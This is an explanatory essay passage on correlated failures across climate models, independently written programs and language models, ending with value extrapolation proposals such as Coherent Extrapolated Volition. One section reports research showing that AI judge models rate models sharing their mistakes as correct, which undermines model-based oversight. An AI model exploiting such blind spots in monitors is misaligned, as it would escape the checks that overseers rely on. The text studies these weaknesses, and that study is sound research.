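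Every method of weighting can also discard good information. A centre may copy a model because it is the best one available, and a rule that gives less weight to related models would then give less weight to good ones. Giving more weight to models that differ from the rest favours outliers. Weighting by accuracy favours models whose errors happen to cancel in today's climate. None of these methods can remove a bias that every family shares, since the weighted average always stays within the range of the existing models.

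Several CMIP6 models had a much higher climate sensitivity than other evidence suggested, and some centres had submitted several versions of one model. According to Kuma and colleagues, the IPCC therefore stopped using the ensemble average for climate sensitivity in its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, and combined several lines of evidence instead. It kept the plain average for some other quantities.

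## Computer programs and language models that make the same mistakes

We can expect climate models that share code to share errors. But programs written by people who have never met, with no code in common, can also fail on the same inputs. Software engineers discovered this in the 1980s, and researchers have recently found a similar pattern in language models, which learn from large collections of text.

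### Voting between programs

Engineers protect machines against worn-out parts by installing spares, but a spare copy of a program does not protect against programming mistakes, because it contains the same ones. In N-version programming, several people or teams instead write the program separately from one specification, a document that states what the program must do. A computer runs all N versions on the same input and uses the majority's answer.

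If each of three versions of a program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

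Some proponents were confident that two versions of a program would fail independently, so they suggested testing them by comparing their outputs on many inputs, without working out the right answers. This method treats agreement as proof of correctness, so it cannot detect a mistake that both programmers made.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to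 enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that others had already tested on several million cases. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs.

Two or more versions of the program failed together on 1,255 of the one million inputs. Given each version's failure rate, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. If failures were independent, three or more versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but they did so on 704 of the one million. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

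Shared teachers do not explain why the students' programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, though their separate failure rates would give only about two joint failures if the programs failed independently.

Some of the mistakes show what the programmers had in common. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first also failed.

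Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosine barely changes when an angle is near zero. The cosine of half a degree is 0.99996, so a program that ignores differences below 0.0001 would treat half a degree as zero. Such mistakes came from gaps in knowledge that many programmers have, so having the programmers work separately could not prevent them.

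### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed casual classroom programming and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

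The critics also thought that a six-page specification allowed little variety among the programs, whereas a later UCLA experiment had used 64 pages. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer document told programmers which algorithms to use, which would make their programs more alike. Their reply is convincing because a specification that dictates the method adds another shared assumption.

In the UCLA experiment, the team found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting the programs. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu thought this contradicted Knight and Leveson's result. But two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and the UCLA team had not reported a test of whether failures were independent. A group led by NASA tested this with 20 programs from four universities and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected independence. John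 Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

Another former student, Mark Joseph, objected that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing versions give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no usable answer has also failed. They are right about an aircraft, which needs an answer to keep flying. Joseph's distinction matters more to someone using agreement as evidence, who would be warned by versions that disagree but could mistake identical wrong outputs for confirmation.

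Voting still made failures much rarer in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while across all possible groups of three programs, a majority failed on about 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures to about one per million.

The shortfall matters most where safety requirements are strictest. American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Running one test system for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

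### Why separate work does not make failures independent

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained that programs could fail on the same inputs without any contact between their programmers, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Let h(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on that particular input is h(x) × h(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of h(x)² over all inputs. Since the variance of h is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

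chance that both fail = (average of h)² + variance of h

If two randomly chosen versions of a program failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise the two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

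Suppose h, the chance that a version fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher. When one version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

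The table compares three cases in which a single version fails on 5,000 inputs per million.

| Chance that a version fails | Two versions both fail, per million | A vote of three fails, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% on every input | 25 | 75 |
| 10% on 5% of inputs, otherwise zero | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50% on 1% of inputs, otherwise zero | 2,500 | 5,000 |

In the last case voting does not help, because a majority is as likely as a single version to be wrong on a hard input. If 60% of programmers would fail on the hard inputs, voting would make the system worse, and adding versions would raise its failure rate toward 1%.

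Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of programmers' versions to fail and the average version fails on about one input in 5,000. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but because some inputs in their case are harder than others, it takes 17.

The formula describes pairs drawn at random from all the programs that people might write. A particular pair may fail together less often than the formula predicts, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. But an engineer cannot count on getting such a pair just by having the programmers work separately.

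### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with this. Developers also use one model to check another's work. How well both practices work depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. They used two public collections of results:

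- On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time.
- On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, two unrelated models that both miss it will match 54% of the time. So the 60% on Helm does not show that the models copied one another or learned from the same text. But for someone who relies on the models' agreement, a plausible wrong answer is as harmful as a common source.

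Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only 91% of the time. The second model's agreement is still useful, but the answers they agree on are wrong more than four times as often as in the first case.

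Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. It is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and are otherwise independent, they will agree on about 81% of the questions. If they agree on 88% instead, their similarity is about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

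Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct, so using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem.

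### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. No vote could have given the right answer to those problems, because no model had produced it.

Chen also estimated how often this should happen from the correlations between pairs of models, and got only about 2%. Correlations between pairs can miss what happens in larger groups. Suppose each of three models fails two questions out of four. They might all fail the first question and then each fail a different one of the others. Or each pair might fail a different question together, and all three might answer the fourth correctly. Every pair shares one failure in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But all three models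 fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

The effective-number formula used for climate models has the same limitation, because it also depends only on pairs. Seventeen is also a small number of problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. Chen's range for the true rate is 3% to 8%.

Language models also share errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Once the researchers subtracted each model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. The average errors had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. This is close to what Eckhardt and Lee described, because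 the models made separate random errors on each question but tended to do badly on the same questions. If the models' biases had been unrelated, averaging all 15 would have reduced them by a factor of 3.9, but in the main data averaging did not reduce them at all.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster. Correlations between human forecasters are typically only 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, and the comparison would be stronger if people had answered the same questions.

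### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many requests have no right answer, so there is no error to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied whether models still give similar answers to such requests. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time.

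The researchers compared answers by using a program to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how close the lists were. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

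Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of their similarity. Neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests.

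Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time metaphor test with 15 newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this figure exaggerates how alike the models are in general. Even so, anyone who polled all 15 models would find overwhelming support for the river, and that would be no reason to think it the best metaphor.

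### What causes the shared errors

Models from the same company tend to make more similar mistakes than models from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, where they had details of how the models were built, sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points. In Chen's tests of 15 models on a mixture of subjects, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. Using models from several companies therefore reduces shared mistakes only slightly.

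Agreement on wrong answers also rose with accuracy. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could account for this, because a weak model gets many easy questions wrong, while a strong one fails mainly on questions that are hard for every model. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain most of the trend in their data.

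Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions out of 1,000. Those 20 could make up half the apparent errors of a strong model that misses only 20 other questions, but at most about 5% of the apparent errors of a weak model that misses 400 others. Two strong models would then often agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions made little difference.

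A test's format can also create shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the order of the options in a multiple-choice test of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors followed the answer letters instead of the questions, and it came mainly from one small model that preferred certain letters.

Training data is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Companies rarely publish what they train on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data, or text that other models wrote, but leave the question open. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. They also found that using a different architecture may not be enough to make mistakes less similar. None of these studies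 tested the explanation directly by training otherwise identical models on different data.

### Whether variety reduces shared errors

Some pairs of models fail more independently than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to identify such pairs without looking at the models' mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compressed them with a program like those that make zip files. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the compressed size indicates how differently two models write.

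They then gave the models questions from ten standard tests and measured how often pairs of models agreed on wrong answers, adjusting for how tempting each wrong answer was to the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers had no such relationship with shared errors, with agreement of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

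Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt, the instructions a user gives a model, reliably made answers more varied, but they measured variety by meaning. A user could therefore get 20 different-looking answers from a model without making its mistakes any more independent.

Varying the method has a better theoretical basis. Suppose half of all programmers who use one method fail on a certain 1% of inputs, and half of those who use another method fail on a different 1%. Two programs written with the same method will often fail on the same inputs, but two written with different methods never will. Varying the method helps because it changes which inputs are hard, which adding more programmers who use the same method does not do.

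*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether using different formal languages reduces shared mistakes. Language models translated descriptions of programming tasks into precise mathematical specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. Using two languages reduced the rate at which pairs agreed on the same wrong specification from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Many shared errors remained, which would be expected if they arose in interpreting the original description, before translation began. Kelly's early experiment at UCLA had the same weakness, because one person wrote the specifications in all three languages that the programmers worked from.

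## Extrapolating human values from varied starting points

Knight and Leveson could count the mistakes in their students' programs because they had a thoroughly tested program to compare them with. No such reference exists for what people would value if they thought about it better, so a researcher who estimates this by value extrapolation needs another way to check the result. One option is to repeat the extrapolation from different starting points and see whether the answer changes.

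### What people would want on reflection

Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. In this example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the helpful thing is to bring the lemonade, because the friend would probably have asked for it if she had known what was there. Several philosophers have used the same idea to explain what is good for people in general.

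In 1986 Peter Railton argued that a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. The two selves may need different things. The fully informed self would have no use for an encyclopedia, but she could still want her actual self to own one.

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in 1994. He held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires. Smith expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in a given situation, while Lewis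 allowed that they might not.

John Rawls described a way to carry out such reflection. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he wrote that people hold considered moral judgments at every level of generality, from views about particular situations to first principles. These judgments often conflict. Someone might believe that people should always keep their promises, and also that a doctor should break a lunch appointment to save a life. The person can give up one of these beliefs or add an exception to the principle. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) explain in *Reflective equilibrium* that the person goes back and forth between commitments and theory, adjusting each until they fit.

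Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person because she would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. On this view, those attitudes make the thing valuable, so there is no independent fact for the result of reflection to match. If two equally good processes lead the same person to different values, neither result is wrong, and the question of what she "really" values may have no single answer. If values instead existed independently of anyone's attitudes, reflection would be like a measurement, and two conflicting results could not both be right.

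### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent AI. He started with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition.

For harder questions, the AI would have to work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also have to estimate how they would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky used three measures to describe how an extrapolation could go wrong:

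- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict themselves. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

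Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but he did not mean a majority vote. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. With too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

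Yudkowsky's proposal would start from everyone alive. He imagined Islamist terrorists advising an atheist programmer. They could not persuade the programmer to extrapolate only Muslims' values, so their best advice would be to include the whole world, and Yudkowsky thought he should follow the advice he would give them. He rejected extrapolating each person separately, partly because a six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, also starts from all existing humans and suggests that nearly all of them might agree on not being turned into paperclips.

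The programmers' initial procedure would estimate which procedure people would prefer, and the preferred one would then replace it. Yudkowsky thought that different initial procedures might all lead to essentially the same final one, or to several, each best by its own standard. He suggested that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out. If none did, he was willing to accept any that gave people a good world to live in, so he did not think the proposal needed a robust result at every level of detail.

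### Christiano's definition

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. An online discussion, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the main steps:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about one person's brain. The definition then searches all possible models for one that explains the data.
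2. The definition places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power.
3. The simulated person can create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, and think for as long as necessary.
4. The process finally produces a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The AI would only have to reason about the simulation's likely result, much as people can predict that careful reflection would not favour torture. Running the simulation would take far more computing power than exists.

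A precise definition makes it easier to find problems. One participant in the discussion argued that the result could be chaotic, because the person's first decisions about the environment would influence all the later ones. The person might also get distracted by simulated pleasures and never finish. Christiano pointed out that a simulated person would soon realize that the situation was hypothetical, and might then start to care more about hypothetical people.

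Yudkowsky's proposal starts with billions of people, while Christiano's starts with one person, who may choose to simulate others. Nobody knows whether the two proposals would produce similar values.

### Why reflection could end in different places

Railton's fully informed self has to know what each of her possible lives would be like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that she may be unable to learn this for all of them. Not knowing about the alternatives is part of what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never considered another way of life. If the idealized self experiences the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, so the order will matter. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she may not be in a fit state to compare them.

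Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how a person reacts to information depends on her character. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about life at sea and react differently. To appreciate every possible life from the inside, the idealized self would have to take on many characters. It is unclear which of them should make the final judgment, or why the original person should accept it.

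Carlsmith thinks the idealized self would be even stranger. To hold all the relevant information, it might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this self recommending a universe full of tiny mirrors that perform a computation he cannot understand, and insisting that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He doubts that there is a fact about whether this being understands more than he does or has gone wrong.

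The procedure also has to include some experiences and leave out others. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist may regard it as brainwashing, and afterward as an insight. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether the idealized self should read such a book:

- A philosopher could look for a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it, such as learning all the facts. But facts do not settle how to weigh one value against another.
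- The person could choose the procedure. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and their choice might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast.
- The idealized version of the person could choose. But the choice then depends on how someone has already idealized her, and a brainwashed person might well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith also worries that a person who eventually read every book and had every experience might still end up with different values depending on which came first. Order would not affect an ideal reasoner's estimate of the probability of a fact. If the odds start at 1:4 and two pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 4 and 0.5, multiplying by the ratios in either order gives final odds of 1:2.

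Real people may not treat arguments this way. Suppose someone rates a proposal at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One argument would raise her rating by 20 points, and another would lower it by 20. But once her rating is more than 15 points from 50, she dismisses any argument for the other side. She ends at 70 if she hears the favourable argument first and at 30 if she hears the unfavourable one first, even though she hears both arguments in either case.

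None of this proves that reflection would lead to different values. Carlsmith accepts that many different procedures might converge, and he thinks their results could agree on some things even if not on everything. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

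### How to do perturbed runs

A perturbed run is a repeat of a value extrapolation with one input changed, such as the framing, the order of arguments or the starting population. Suppose researchers want to know whether people would, after reflection, support letting hospitals buy kidneys from living donors. They could proceed as follows:

1. They choose a baseline. The simulated people read about "paying donors", hear first that payment would save lives and then that it could exploit the poor, and represent the adults of city A. The researchers also decide in advance what would count as a different answer, such as a different majority.
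2. They repeat the baseline without changing anything. If the answer varies, they know how much of any later difference could be due to chance.
3. They change only the framing, from "paying donors" to "selling organs".
4. They restore the framing and change only the order, so that the argument about exploitation comes first.
5. They restore the order and change only the starting population, to the adults of city B.
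6. They try the changes together. With two versions of each input there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

The invented results below show why the last step is necessary.

| Framing | First argument | Population | Support after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying donors | Saving lives | City A | 64% |
| Selling organs | Saving lives | City A | 61% |
| Paying donors | Exploitation | City A | 60% |
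| Paying donors | Saving lives | City B | 62% |
| Selling organs | Exploitation | City A | 41% |
| Selling organs | Saving lives | City B | 59% |
| Paying donors | Exploitation | City B | 58% |
| Selling organs | Exploitation | City B | 39% |

Changing the framing alone lowers support by 3 points, and changing the order alone lowers it by 4. Changing both lowers support to 41%, rather than the 57% we would see if the effects added up, perhaps because people who have just read about "selling organs" find the argument about exploitation much more convincing. A researcher who changed one input at a time would have concluded that the majority was robust. Changing one assumption at a time could also have missed the problem in the group selection models.

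Real extrapolations would involve far more than eight combinations. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders, so researchers would have to pick some at random. If 5% of the orders lead to a different conclusion, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%.

### What usually stays fixed

A researcher can change a framing by rewriting a sentence. Other parts of a value extrapolation are much harder to change, because a new version would mean designing much of the procedure again. They are therefore likely to be shared assumptions, which perturbed runs cannot test:

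- The simulating model predicts how people would respond to each argument. If it underestimates how often people change their minds, it will do so in every run. Adding a second language model may not help much, since different language models often make the same mistakes.
- The model's data come from what people have said, written or done. Every run will represent people who left few records less accurately, whichever city they live in.
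- The definition of better reflection determines which changes of mind count as improvements. Most definitions favour calm over strong emotion, for example, and Carlsmith asks what justifies preferring "a cool hour" to a hot one if there is no independent truth about values.
- The stopping rule determines when reflection is finished. If the rule is to stop when opinions have not changed for a simulated year, no run will include an argument that people would think of only in the third year.
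- The method of combining people turns many sets of values into one answer.

The rule for combining preferences can reverse a result without any change in what the simulated people think. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 are mildly in favour of a proposal, 10 are strongly against it and 30 don't care. A majority vote supports the proposal by 60 to 10. If a strong preference counts seven times as much as a mild one, the proposal loses by 70 to 60. If every perturbed run uses majority voting, the runs could all agree without showing that the result depends on that rule.

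### Order and framing effects among philosophers

Nobody has carried out a full value extrapolation, but researchers have tested some of its parts, including how much order and framing affect moral judgments. Professional philosophers are a useful group to study because they have spent years practising the kind of reflection that an extrapolation is supposed to improve.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. In a larger experiment, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and instructed them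 to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

Each participant judged two cases in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar, but doing so kills one other person. All participants judged Switch, in which he diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one man. Half also judged Push, in which he pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar. The other half judged Drop instead, in which he drops the victim through a trapdoor.

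Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first but 4.2 when it came after one of the other cases. As a result, 24% of participants who saw Switch first rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. Philosophers showed no clear advantage over the other participants. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the figures for both pairs of cases together were 26% and 56%.

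The same participants read about a disaster that would kill 800 people without action. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save no one. (Some read an equivalent case with 600 people.) When the choices were described by how many would die, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with only 32% when they were described by how many would be saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

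The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time participants spent on the boxcar cases, but did not reduce the effects of order or framing. Familiarity with the cases, claimed expertise and a previously stable opinion did not reduce these effects either. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

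One objection is that the two descriptions may not mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect regardless of when a case appeared. Instead, answers moved closer to an even split when participants had just seen a similar case with the opposite wording.

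These results are a good reason to test any value extrapolation for order and framing effects, since expertise and a minute of extra thought did not remove them. They are weak evidence about what years of reflection would do, because the participants did not discuss the cases or learn that order had influenced them. Their general principles may also be steadier than their judgments about cases. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect when the cases came in one order, and 46% did when they came in the other. But in the 2015 study the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

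### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Computer simulations can follow reflection until it stops, which experiments with people cannot. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model of Rawls's method in which a simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory. The person adjusts them in turn, each time looking for the change that most improves a score:

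score = (weight 1 × account) + (weight 2 × systematicity) + (weight 3 × faithfulness)

Account is how well the theory fits the current commitments, systematicity is how much the theory explains with few principles, and faithfulness is how close the current commitments are to the original ones. The simulations showed that this process can improve a person's commitments. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects* adds that it always reaches a fixed point, where adjustment stops.

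Even if reflection is guaranteed to stop, it could stop in different places. For example, a person might end up with either a simple theory that requires giving up some original beliefs or a complicated one that preserves them. The table gives each theory an invented score from 0 to 1 on the three criteria.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
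|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Complicated theory | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The weights help define what counts as better reflection. If a researcher varies the person's original beliefs but always uses the first set of weights, simple theories will have an advantage in every run. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* shows how to avoid this by reporting simulations with many different weights and starting commitments, and with four versions of the model.

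The starting population matters too. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium. The community seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even with many restrictions on how members deliberated. This counts against Smith's expectation that people who reflect well will come to agree. But the simulated people had no emotions or new experiences. Real people might agree more because they share a human psychology, or less because they have more to disagree about.

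### Language models as stand-ins for people

A practical value extrapolation would probably use a language model to simulate people, so the model's sensitivity to wording matters. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the format, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for a number instead of a written answer.

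The standard deviation between the countries' answers was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who saw such a shift in a perturbed run could easily mistake it for a difference between cultures.

In a second test, the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Telling them to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three.

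The available answers can also create a preference. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to favour one country or the other. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. A value extrapolation would normally also offer the same set of answers in every run.

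Changing the starting population may be difficult. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people from different countries. A program that searched for better instructions and examples reduced this ratio to 1.94, so people from another country were still a better guide, on average, than the model. If researchers replace city A with city B in a prompt and get the same result, the model may have failed to represent either city.

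The researchers also found that a few cultural dimensions are poor predictors of the rest, for people as well as for models. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of those dimensions. When they used only a few, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. Two runs that agree about kidney sales could therefore disagree about many other things, so researchers should compare their answers to a wide range of questions.

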